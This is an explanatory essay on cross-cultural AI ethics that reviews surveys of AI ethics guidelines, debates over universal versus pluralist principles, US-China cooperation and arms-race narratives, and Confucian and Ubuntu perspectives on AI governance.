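# Value Pluralism and Shared Global Principles in Cross-Cultural AI Ethics

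## How much do the world's AI ethics guidelines agree?

Cross-cultural AI ethics is the study of how moral traditions around the world bear on the design, use and regulation of artificial intelligence. Its central dispute is whether one set of ethical principles should apply to AI everywhere. Some scholars and officials want a single set because companies sell the same systems in many countries and a harm is equally serious wherever it occurs. Others hold that people in different societies have good reasons to weigh privacy, family or social order differently, and that a single worldwide list will in practice reflect the values of whoever wrote it.

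Much of the argument is about AI ethics guidelines, in which governments, companies or other bodies state how AI should be developed and used. Lawyers call these documents soft law because they are not legally binding. At least two hundred exist, and many use the same words, but it is harder to tell whether they agree.

The debate involves three philosophical positions. Universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for everyone, whatever their culture. Value pluralism is the view that there are several sound values or moral traditions, which can't be reduced to one or ranked once and for all. Relativism is the view that moral claims are right or wrong only relative to a culture. Suppose a hospital wants to feed patients' records into a diagnostic AI. In one town patients expect to decide for themselves, while in another families decide together. A universalist may hold that the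 hospital needs each patient's own consent in both towns. A relativist holds that each town's custom determines what is right there. A pluralist thinks that personal control and family care are both real goods, which the towns may reasonably balance differently, but can still condemn a hospital that secretly sells the records. Pluralists therefore need not be relativists, though critics often treat any doubt about global principles as the claim that every practice is acceptable.

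Researchers can check claims about a "global consensus" on AI ethics by counting the guidelines that take each position. These counts cannot settle which position is correct, because people can agree on something false.

### The survey of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) investigated whether a global agreement on AI ethics was emerging. No single database of AI ethics guidelines existed, so they had to search for them.

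They began with four link hubs, web pages that collect such documents, and kept 27 documents. Next they searched Google for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", using a private browser window and erasing cookies so that their search history would not shape the results. They followed every link in the first 30 results for each phrase and screened the rest up to the 200th, which added 28 documents. Citation chaining, which means checking the documents already found for references to others, added 17. They watched for new releases until 23 April 2019 and added a final 12. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a closely related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

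One researcher then read everything and tagged each relevant passage. Of the 3,457 tags, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted the tags into categories, then sorted the categories again, and arrived at thirteen ethical themes. They merged two of these into closely related themes, leaving eleven.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | What the coders counted under it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
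| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, interpretability, disclosure, communication and similar |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | equality, inclusion, non-bias, non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress, the chance to challenge a decision and more |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | safety, security, precaution, prevention, bodily or mental integrity |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
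| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, social good, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice, self-determination, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust only |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy, resources |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity only |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

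No principle appears in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues describe an emerging convergence on the first five because each appears in more than half. Beneficence ranks sixth, two documents short of a majority.

The breadth of each category, shown in the last column, affects its count. A document counted toward justice and fairness if it mentioned bias, accessibility or the right to redress, but toward dignity only if it mentioned dignity itself. That explains part of the gap between the 68 documents counted for justice and fairness and the 13 for dignity, but not all of it, because the privacy category was nearly as narrow and still reached 47. The counts also record only whether a document mentions a principle, so a blog post by the games company Unity and a 183-page report from the British House of Lords each add at most one to any count.

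### One principle, several meanings

The three researchers found less agreement when they compared what issuers had written under each heading. Issuers diverged on all eleven principles. They differed in how they interpret a principle, why they think it is important, which issues, domains or actors they apply it to, and how they want to put it into practice.

Some issuers of AI ethics guidelines present privacy as a value to uphold and others as a right to protect, while many never define it and discuss data protection or data security instead. They also differ on why it matters: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, links privacy to freedom in its Asilomar principles, while the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog links it to trust. To protect privacy, some favour technical methods such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can pick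 out an individual. Others call for more research and public awareness, and others for new laws or certificates. A company that adds noise to its data and a parliament that passes a privacy law can both claim to support privacy, but only the law gives citizens a claim they can bring to court.

The guidelines' disagreement over who should act is clearest in how they assign responsibility. Different documents assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Sage, a British software company, wanted AI itself held accountable in something like the way a person is. But the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, and the trade union federation UNI Global held that only humans can bear ultimate responsibility for a machine.

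Guidelines also leave open which principle should take priority when two conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example of biased training data. Larger, more diverse datasets may reduce the bias, but giving people more control over their own data, to protect their privacy and autonomy, may make such datasets harder to assemble. Two governments could therefore endorse both principles and still make opposite decisions.

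The survey doesn't directly support a cultural explanation for these differences. Sage and the research council are both British. The patterns it does report usually follow the type of organization. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits, private companies mostly suggest technical solutions, and companies refer to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also emphasizes the differences between types of issuer. So the agreement on principles is shallow, but that could be due as much to commercial interest and professional habit as to moral tradition.

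### How global was the sample?

The 2019 preprint assigns 20 documents to the United States and 14 to the United Kingdom. One of these, from the Information Accountability Foundation, was later reassigned from the United Kingdom to the United States, making the counts 21 and 13. The European Union and its member states other than the United Kingdom account for 19, and Japan for four. Canada, Iceland, Norway, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia have one each, and the remaining 19 come from international bodies or have no assigned country. The list includes no documents from African or South American countries, or from Chinese issuers. The Beijing AI Principles came out in May 2019, about a month after the cut-off.

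Because 34 of the 84 documents are American or British, a principle can appear in more than half of the corpus with little support from the rest. It needs 43 documents to pass that threshold, so a principle found in all 34 would need only nine of the other 50, less than a fifth, to count as a point of convergence.

Issuers in Asian countries produced eight of the documents. Transparency could still have appeared in 73 documents if all eight had left it out, so the total doesn't show whether any Asian issuer endorsed the principle. The footnotes show that at least two addressed it. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence calls for more disclosure, and Singapore's data protection commission connects transparency with trust.

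Language narrows the sample further. All six search phrases were in English, and only two of the 84 titles are in another language, one in French and one in Italian. Greek was an eligible language, but the list includes no Greek issuer. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus may favour English results. They also observe that richer countries are shaping the debate more than others, and worry about the neglect of local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

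Some later writers credit Jobin and her co-authors with showing more than their survey did. *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 14 experts, cites the survey as revealing that fairness metrics mostly encode Western liberal assumptions about autonomy and procedural justice. That may be right, but the survey counted and compared statements of principle and did not test this claim. Its concern about Western dominance was over who issued the documents.

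### Do later surveys fix the problem?

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) examined a larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries. The team, based mainly in Brazil, found the documents through two public repositories and web searches, then sorted their principles into 17 groups. The most common groups resemble those of 2019, with the addition of a group covering reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appears in 78 percent of the documents. North American and European documents have the same top five groups.

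In the Asian documents, beneficence and non-maleficence (74 percent) replace accountability (70 percent) in fifth place. This gap is weak evidence of a distinct Asian moral outlook because the sample is small. It includes 23 documents from East Asia, which make up most of the Asian total, and on a base of 23 the gap amounts to one document.

A later survey covered more than twice as many documents as the 2019 survey, but the combined share from the United States and the United Kingdom barely changed, from 40 percent to 41 percent. In the later survey, the United States supplies 29 percent of the documents, the United Kingdom 12 percent, China 5.5 percent, India 0.5 percent, and the whole of Africa one document. The survey says of this imbalance that "we seem unable to escape this result".

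The language bias also remains. The team read documents written in or translated into English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Adding Portuguese and Spanish opens the survey to Latin America, though only seven documents came from there. All five languages are European, so the survey could include a document written in Chinese only if someone had translated it. A 2022 draft by Corrêa and colleagues lists Chinese among the languages, but the published paper does not. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that although researchers in China published 102,161 AI papers in 2019, against 74,386 in the United States, the survey has more than five American guidelines for every Chinese one.

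Even with perfect translation, a survey of guidelines would also miss people who express their views in other forms. One survey found a single African document at a time when 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection and privacy legislation and Mauritius had an AI strategy. Where a survey finds no guidelines, people may have written a law or an academic paper instead of a list of principles.

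*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) compares 54 declarations issued between 2017 and 2025, including 45 national declarations from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. Privacy, transparency, inclusion and autonomy each appear in more than three quarters of the African declarations. Accountability and safety appear in all the Asian declarations, privacy and fairness in 88 percent, and transparency in 75 percent. All the European declarations include transparency but, surprisingly, only half include privacy. The EU has had a strict data protection law in force since 2018, and the drafters of a national declaration may see little need to repeat it, so the lower figure is weak evidence that Europeans care less about privacy.

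Mentions of environmental sustainability have increased the most, from 14 of 84 documents in the 2019 survey to at least three quarters of the declarations from each of Africa, Asia and Europe in the newer one. The comparison is loose because the newer sample consists mostly of government texts and extends six years later, but it suggests that the ranking of principles depends heavily on whose documents researchers count, and when.

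These regional figures are best treated as rough. A single researcher did all the coding. The 45 national declarations average about eleven per region across four regions, so one declaration can shift a region's percentage by about nine points. The abstract reports "universal adoption" of privacy, fairness and accountability at 100 percent, which must count regions rather than declarations, since half the European declarations omit privacy. The selection also favours countries prominent in earlier comparative studies, including the surveys of 2019 and 2023, so some of their gaps carry over.

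Chinese sources add a complication of another kind. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin for privacy professionals, newer Chinese guidelines set out nine principles. Fairness, transparency and privacy are among them, next to less familiar items such as "risk rationality". That looks like convergence. But *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022), a review of papers from Chinese academia, found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines, and European texts dominated. The EU's data protection regulation came up in 43 papers and its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 40, while all Chinese government guidelines together came up in 28. (Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics managed 37.)

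AI ethics guidelines are not independent of one another. Their drafters read each other's work, and a shared list of principles may have spread from a few influential texts. The origin of the overlap may matter little to a diplomat who needs common language for a treaty, but it matters a great deal to a universalist who wants to argue that separate traditions arrive at the same principles on their own.

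The surveys draw mixed conclusions from their results. In another version of their paper, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) recommend writing the areas of consensus into future regulation, but shortly afterwards they say that one of the field's biggest challenges is that ethical principles "cannot be universalized". The two statements are compatible if the consensus is about which words to use and the difficulty is in applying them.

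Jobin and colleagues took a similar position in 2019. They wanted governments to harmonize their AI agendas, with intergovernmental organizations as mediators, but wrote that harmonization "should not come at the costs of obliterating cultural and moral pluralism". They called for deliberative mechanisms to help people from different regions work through their disagreements about the values at stake in AI, but did not specify what those mechanisms would look like.

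## Can people who disagree about values agree on rules for AI?

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argued that people from different cultures can cooperate on AI without first resolving most of their disagreements about values.

The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2019, where researchers from Cambridge and Bath met others from universities and institutes in China and Japan. Its five authors worked in Cambridge and Beijing. They wrote about cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other, because these regions led in AI and already dominated the debate about its ethics. They acknowledged that everyone affected by AI deserves a say, but most of their evidence is about China and the United States, so it is a weaker guide to what the governments of Kenya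 or Peru might accept.

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" (2020) argues that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust between East and West than people suppose. It also argues that countries can cooperate without agreeing about every use of AI, and that people can sometimes settle on a practical rule while disagreeing about the values behind it.

### What each side gets wrong about the other

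China does regulate data privacy, though many Western commentators assume it hardly does. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that in November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards, and that a month later another ministry listed 41 apps that had to change. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China also misjudge the West, because they tend to treat the United States as typical and so miss how much American and European privacy rules differ.

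The app bans show that Chinese authorities restrict what companies do with personal data. Many Western critics worry more about what the state itself collects. The bans are less relevant to that concern, and the ministry that banned the 100 apps also runs the police.

China's social credit system is a better example. Western journalists and politicians have often described it as a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars cited in the paper describe a web of separate schemes, in which financial institutions issue most of the scores and many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. The single score that some people fear did not exist, though the paper also says there are probably real reasons for concern about the system.

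They also cite the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", but they warn that cultures may rank the same principles differently. The surveys of guidelines also found that issuers use the same words for different things, so this evidence is weaker. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Clare, Ibrahim and Richardson (2025) analysed more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents and found common ground on the risks of AI and on how to govern it. Because they read the documents in their original languages, the overlap is unlikely to come from bad translation, though governments and companies don't always do what they publish.

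The best-known example involves the translation of China's 2017 plan for AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues translate the plan's goal for 2030 as becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world", but some English versions said "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI", and that their government had said so.

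Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the". The paper's support for the softer reading comes from participants in its workshop and from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, who had some reason to prefer it. The reading may still be right, and Schmidt's "dominate" is stronger than either translation. But an American official who worries about China's military use of AI would probably worry about "a primary" centre too.

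### Where countries need to agree

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think international agreement is essential for some military uses of AI. Automated targeting could violate humanitarian law, and systems that respond faster than people can think could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. Each country may gain an advantage by building such weapons, but all may be less safe if every country does. The researchers also see a particular need for agreement when developers build a system in one region and people use it in another.

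Health care is their main example of acceptable variation. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in treatment differently, and the authors think regional standards for health care may be necessary as well as possible. The hospital from the previous section could then follow local custom on whether patients or families decide.

These categories overlap. A diagnostic system that a California company sells to a hospital in Osaka is both medical and cross-border. Countries could agree on how the company must test the system and what it must disclose, and let Japan decide who consents to its use. The paper leaves the question of where to draw the line to further research, and says that people from different cultures should decide it together.

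The military example also shows that differences in values are not always what prevents agreement. Cultural difference explains little of the disagreement over lethal autonomous weapons, one of the issues on which the authors most want agreement. According to the campaign figures in the paper, 28 countries supported a ban on these weapons in 2018. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, while China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them. Russia and the United States have very different political values, but both have powerful militaries that stand to gain from the technology.

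Looser cooperation may be enough for less dangerous matters. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes international forums whose members agree on using AI to solve shared problems without demanding uniform regulation.

### The same rule for different reasons

The claim that people can agree in practice while disagreeing about values draws partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a particular case or rule but not on the theory behind it. Suppose a hospital committee votes not to let a program decide which patients get a ventilator. Some members think only a human may make such a choice, others think the program will treat disabled patients unjustly, and the committee never has to decide who is right.

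The philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus is more demanding, because each group must endorse the same norm for reasons found in its own moral or religious tradition. A government that bans a weapon only because it can't yet build one isn't part of such a consensus, and may drop the ban once it can.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues take their main example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who discussed how people from different traditions justify human rights. Taylor thought that Buddhists and Western philosophers could arrive at the same norms of human rights, even though many Western philosophers give the human agent a unique place in the cosmos and Buddhists give the human agent much less importance.

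The paper also argues that important treaties would have been impossible if countries first had to agree on fundamental ethics, and cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty shows that governments with very different values can adopt the same rule. But no nuclear-armed state had joined it when the paper came out, so it is a poor example of agreement among the countries whose behaviour matters most.

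The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms with several justifications risk becoming too "thin" and losing their moral content. If Buddhists, Kantians and Confucians can all sign a statement, it may be because the statement requires nothing of them. Johnny Søraker, who had defended a pragmatic approach to shared norms in 2006, acknowledged a similar worry that such agreements would be fragile. He replied that a norm is more robust when people can justify it from several moral perspectives. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues adopt this reply, but they agree with Wong that it would be concerning if the parties' reasons had little moral content, or if one culture used pragmatic arguments to force its values on others.

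Søraker's reply works only if the norm is specific enough to rule something out. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, give an example that fails this test. All G20 members support fairness in AI. They write that implementing fairness in the EU involves banning facial recognition (the EU's AI Act ultimately banned only some uses), while China permits systems that recognize people's ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Wong's objection is right about this fairness principle, which rules out neither policy. A rule that a human must approve every nuclear launch would pass the test. Governments could support it out of respect for human life, religious duty or fear of accidents, and still know what counted as breaking it.

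"Robust" can also mean either well justified or likely to last. If people with very different moral theories all condemn a practice, we have more reason to think it is wrong, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any one theory. But their agreement doesn't guarantee that they will all keep to the rule, since each group has only its own reasons for following it. If the Buddhists lose theirs, the Kantians' reasons won't keep them committed. Losing one group matters less for a norm like free consent to medical research, which one country can uphold after another abandons it, than for an arms agreement, which can collapse when a single major power leaves.

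The overlap between existing guidelines is not yet an overlapping consensus, because many drafters read and borrowed from each other. Such a consensus could still develop if people find good reasons in their own traditions for norms they adopted from abroad, but someone has to work those reasons out.

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) sees this exchange as the source of shared values. He counts the 2020 paper among many works that treat culture as something to manage within an existing ethical scheme. The criticism is only partly fair, because the 2020 paper also calls for scholars from different cultures to create shared visions of the future. Younas bases his view on the keywords in a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles, which he says often refer to or echo one another. This evidence shows that the drafters influenced each other, but not that they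 did so as equals.

### Misunderstanding or rival interests?

The examples of privacy, social credit and translation show that people in China and the West misread each other, but not how much of the mistrust comes from misreading and how much from rival interests. To find out, researchers would need to study cases in which someone corrected a misunderstanding and check whether trust improved. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues concede that they leave the power of states and companies largely unexamined, and that this power probably creates barriers beyond misunderstandings and differences in values.

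Roberts and colleagues start with power relations between states. No world government can enforce their agreements, so each state has to guess whether the others will keep their word. AI makes this harder because the same breakthrough can strengthen both an economy and an army. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to hinder China's AI development, China has used industrial policy to become more competitive, and the EU has tried to reduce its reliance on foreign technology.

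International institutions could help by giving governments a place to negotiate and share information. But Roberts and colleagues describe a crowded system in which several bodies write AI standards, so companies can choose the one they like. Voluntary agreements have done little to change behaviour. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools, and the rest faced no penalty.

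The chip controls are a useful test of the two explanations. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that the controls undermined prospects for cooperation. The delegate had understood the controls correctly. American officials meant to slow China down, and a clearer explanation of their policy would have confirmed that.

Shared values do not guarantee agreement either. Roberts and colleagues note that members of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, disagree about what kind of international rules AI needs, with the EU favouring regulation and the United States favouring a lighter approach.

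The two explanations are compatible, however. Roberts and colleagues themselves think talk of an "arms race" has made governments trust each other less, and someone with an interest in rivalry can spread a misunderstanding. ÓhÉigeartaigh has moved toward this view since 2020. In 2023 he told the writer Miranda Gabbott that he worried about companies using the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving too fast. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott adds that Schmidt warned of Chinese dominance and later led a US government commission on AI and national security, while his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal contracts. This suggests that correcting the translation would not have ended talk of an arms race, though it does not show that Schmidt misread the Chinese plan on purpose.

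In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that Chinese leaders were concentrating on spreading AI through the economy. They found no sign of a state crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They concluded that there is "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood".

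He has since put it more strongly, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), based largely on a paper he co-wrote, describes how American technology companies used the story to seek military contracts and resist regulation. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge AGI project, and an official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues that the arms race framing has weakened regulation in the United States.

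This later work strengthens the claim that Americans misunderstand China, but it weakens the case for the 2020 remedy, because companies that profit from a misunderstanding have a reason to keep repeating it, however many documents scholars translate. The picture of China could also go out of date, since several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI and the country's five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

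Zeng Yi and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, also co-led a December 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang et al.). The report gives geopolitics a much larger role than the 2020 paper did. It blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for a growing "trust deficit", and proposes a UN-centred framework that could eventually include binding conventions. The writing group was based in Beijing, and its criticism of export controls matches the Chinese government's, so the wording is not necessarily ÓhÉigeartaigh's.

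Zeng and colleagues base their consensus on an approach they call "People-Centered and AI for Good". They argue, correctly, that nearly every government claims to protect dignity, well-being and safety. But this is the kind of agreement that worried Wong, because a government could defend almost any AI policy as good for its people.

### What became of the recommendations

The 2020 paper recommends that academics translate important documents, set up exchanges for doctoral students and postdocs, hold major conferences on different continents and do more research together.

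They followed some of this themselves. The paper also came out in Chinese, and Cambridge and Beijing continued to collaborate. The International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* records a December 2021 workshop organized by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Cambridge and Tsinghua University. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng chaired another a year later, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

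Other researchers have kept working together too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found significant academic cooperation between the United States and China, and some between companies, despite limited cooperation between the governments. China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in a student-oriented journal's essay contest, goes further, arguing that joint research on AI governance intensified while policy cooperation broke down. This supports the authors' belief that academics can talk when officials can't, but it also shows that those conversations may do little to change what officials do.

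Governments have also made the conversations harder. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Zeng worked, on a trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The authors had hoped that moving conferences between continents would let more people take part, but moving a conference would not remove restrictions based on sanctions. In March 2026, Chinese scientific groups boycotted a leading AI conference because it had cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, according to the Chinese state-run service Xinhua Silk Road.

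Zeng took the case to politicians on 30 April 2026, when he spoke on Capitol Hill at a panel chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, alongside Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. In the transcript published by Tsinghua's I-AIIG, Xue names geopolitics as one reason international efforts have been ineffective, and proposes that the United States and China start with safety standards and emergency protocols, where their interests coincide. Transformer reports that conservatives attacked Sanders for meeting Chinese officials, but within about a week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

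### When agreement on rules may not be enough

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues make one large exception to their thesis for AI that is far more capable than people, which some researchers fear could be catastrophic unless its designers align it with human values. They write that such AI would make it much more important and urgent to reach global consensus on shared values and to find ways to make systems respect values that people do not share.

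An incompletely theorized agreement covers the cases its makers had in mind. Suppose two countries agree that medical AI must not deceive patients, one because deception violates the patient's autonomy and the other because it damages trust within families. Then a family asks a system not to tell a dying grandmother her diagnosis. The first country wants the system to answer her questions truthfully, while the second may think her family's trust requires keeping the secret. The countries' diplomats can negotiate an exception. A very capable system that acts on its own would keep encountering cases that nobody had negotiated, and would have to settle them by whatever values its designers had given it.

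In 2020 the authors noted that most experts expected such systems to be decades away, and that reaching the necessary agreements might also take decades. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke pointed out in The Wire China that by 2025 American executives were predicting AGI within a few years, while most of China's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. Zeng is among the Chinese researchers who take the danger seriously, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. But governments that disagree about how soon such systems will arrive will probably also disagree about how urgently they need to settle on shared values.

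## What would Confucian and Ubuntu ethics change?

An overlapping consensus on AI would have to draw on traditions outside the West. Writers who think Western philosophy dominates AI ethics often turn to Confucian ethics, which has influenced East Asia for more than two thousand years, and to Ubuntu, a southern African ethic. Both are relational ethics, which start from relationships and the duties they create rather than from the individual. They could change who has a say over an AI system and what its developers owe to people who never use it.

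### Roles, ritual and harmony

*Lessons from li* (Jecker and Chung, 2025) contrasts the Confucian view that people gain moral worth by doing well in their roles and relationships with Kantian and utilitarian views. Kantians think people have moral worth because they can reason about right and wrong, while utilitarians think any being counts if it can suffer. Confucianism has five main relationships: ruler and subject, father and son, elder and younger brother, husband and wife, and friends. People achieve personhood by degrees, so a son becomes more fully a person by caring well for his father. Some Confucians think a person is nothing more than these roles. Others think the roles are necessary but not the whole of a person, so a person can still object to a role.

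*Ren*, or humaneness, is the kindness people show each other within these relationships. *Li*, or ritual propriety, covers the ceremonies and manners through which they show it. Harmony (*he*) means balancing different things so that they work well together, as a cook balances the ingredients of a soup. It does not require sameness, so a minister who disagrees with the ruler can contribute to it.

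The bioethicists Jecker and Chung use li to suggest how people from different cultures should handle disagreement. They object that the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health puts human autonomy first among its six principles and neglects the relationships in which people use AI. They want the drafters of international guidelines to treat East Asian and Western ideas of personhood as equals from the outset and to look for compromises. Under li, the drafters should also be courteous and humble about their own culture, because small signs of respect affect whether people keep talking when they disagree deeply.

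Li can help people with different values listen to each other, but it leaves open what the guidelines should say. Suppose an old man has talked to the same companion robot every day for years, and the manufacturer wants to erase its memory. On some Confucian views, the robot could count as a person because of its relationship with him. A Kantian or a utilitarian would reply that a robot that can neither reason morally nor feel has no moral claim of its own. After listening to each other, the two sides would still have to decide whether the manufacturer may erase the memory.

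Jecker and Chung deny that their pluralism leads to relativism, but they also reject standards independent of every culture, which makes it harder to criticize a practice that a whole society accepts. Because they rule out harming people, they still have some grounds for criticism, though societies disagree about what counts as harm.

### Is China's "harmony" Confucian?

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares eight principles from a Chinese national expert committee with the seven requirements of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Both lists include fairness, privacy and safety, and both documents call for transparency. The Chinese list begins with "harmony and friendship", and the nearest European item is "societal and environmental well-being". Only the European list gives human oversight its own heading.

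Fung and Etienne think the shared words conceal different kinds of demand:

| Topic | EU expert group | Chinese expert committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | AI "must be fair" | Developers should remove prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible" |
| Transparency | Processes must be transparent | Developers should keep improving transparency |
| Inclusion | Protect people who may face discrimination, for example over gender, ethnicity or disability | Upgrade all industries, narrow gaps between regions and prevent data monopolies |
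| Privacy | Protect personal data from companies and the state | Protect personal data from companies and criminals, while the state keeps full access |

Fung and Etienne describe the European requirements as rules in the tradition of Kant, written by people who remember totalitarian governments. They describe the Chinese principles mostly as goals, with some appeals to good character and a few strict prohibitions, such as the ban on illegal use of personal data. A developer who reduces discrimination in a system without eliminating it may therefore have complied with the Chinese principles but has failed to meet a European requirement. Fung and Etienne trace the Chinese goals to a Confucian belief that virtuous and competent rulers should guide society.

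Two documents can't show that Confucianism caused the difference in their wording. A government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly has a reason to prefer "as much as possible", whatever its philosophical tradition. Some of Fung and Etienne's evidence also counts against the cultural explanation. They say that Chinese citizens accept state access to their data partly because the Confucian tradition teaches trust in the heads of family and state. Yet they report that people in Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, trust their government less than people in many EU countries do, particularly since the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. People's recent experience of their government may affect their trust as much as an inherited philosophy does.

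There is evidence that the official appeal to harmony is sincerely Confucian. The committee asks people for "self-discipline" and a sense of social responsibility, terms that have more to do with moral character than with regulation. Fung and Etienne cite survey research in which most East Asians in countries with a Confucian tradition favoured paternalistic rule by capable leaders. Jecker and Chung add that families still pass on Confucian values, though schools teach them less than they once did.

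Evidence also suggests that harmony is state policy in China. The reformers of the May Fourth Movement in 1919 rejected Confucius in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", but decades later Chinese leaders revived the "harmonious society" as part of the national identity. Fung and Etienne link China's ban on disinformation to the belief that it spreads discord. But if harmony combines differences as a soup combines ingredients, it needs some disagreement, and in Confucian thought both rulers and subjects have duties. Yet the privacy principle restricts companies without limiting the state's access to data.

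Both readings are probably correct, since "harmony" has Confucian roots and the government chooses how to use the word. A good test of a policy is whether a citizen could appeal to harmony against an official. Fung and Etienne describe Chinese AI systems that check officials' property transfers and land deals for corruption. These systems hold officials to the duties of their role, although other officials run the checks.

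Fung and Etienne conclude that the two sets of principles complement each other and that countries should adopt them together through international standards. That could work for fairness, where one document sets a minimum and the other a direction, but not for privacy, because no standard can both keep a patient's records from the state and give the state full access to them.

### What Ubuntu asks of developers

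People often sum up Ubuntu, a Zulu term, as "a person is a person through other persons". In Ubuntu, as in Confucian ethics, people gain personhood through relationships. Under Ubuntu, people should also actively seek harmony with their community, not just leave others alone.

*The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) is mainly about who benefits from AI. Computer makers use Congolese cobalt and developers train models on African data, but most of the wealth goes to a few rich countries. Many Africans are also left out. Some appear in no database, others only in part, and some are recorded but have too little money to interest companies or governments. Gwagwa and colleagues want Africans to have a say in the terms of their inclusion and a share of AI's benefits. They would keep the common principles and use Ubuntu to guide how people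 apply them. For instance, they say Ubuntu reinforces solidarity, which the 2019 survey found in only six of 84 documents.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) give developers more detailed instructions. They argue that trust is a relationship people build over time, and that many existing frameworks instead treat it as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means telling people why developers designed a system as they did and what values it reflects.

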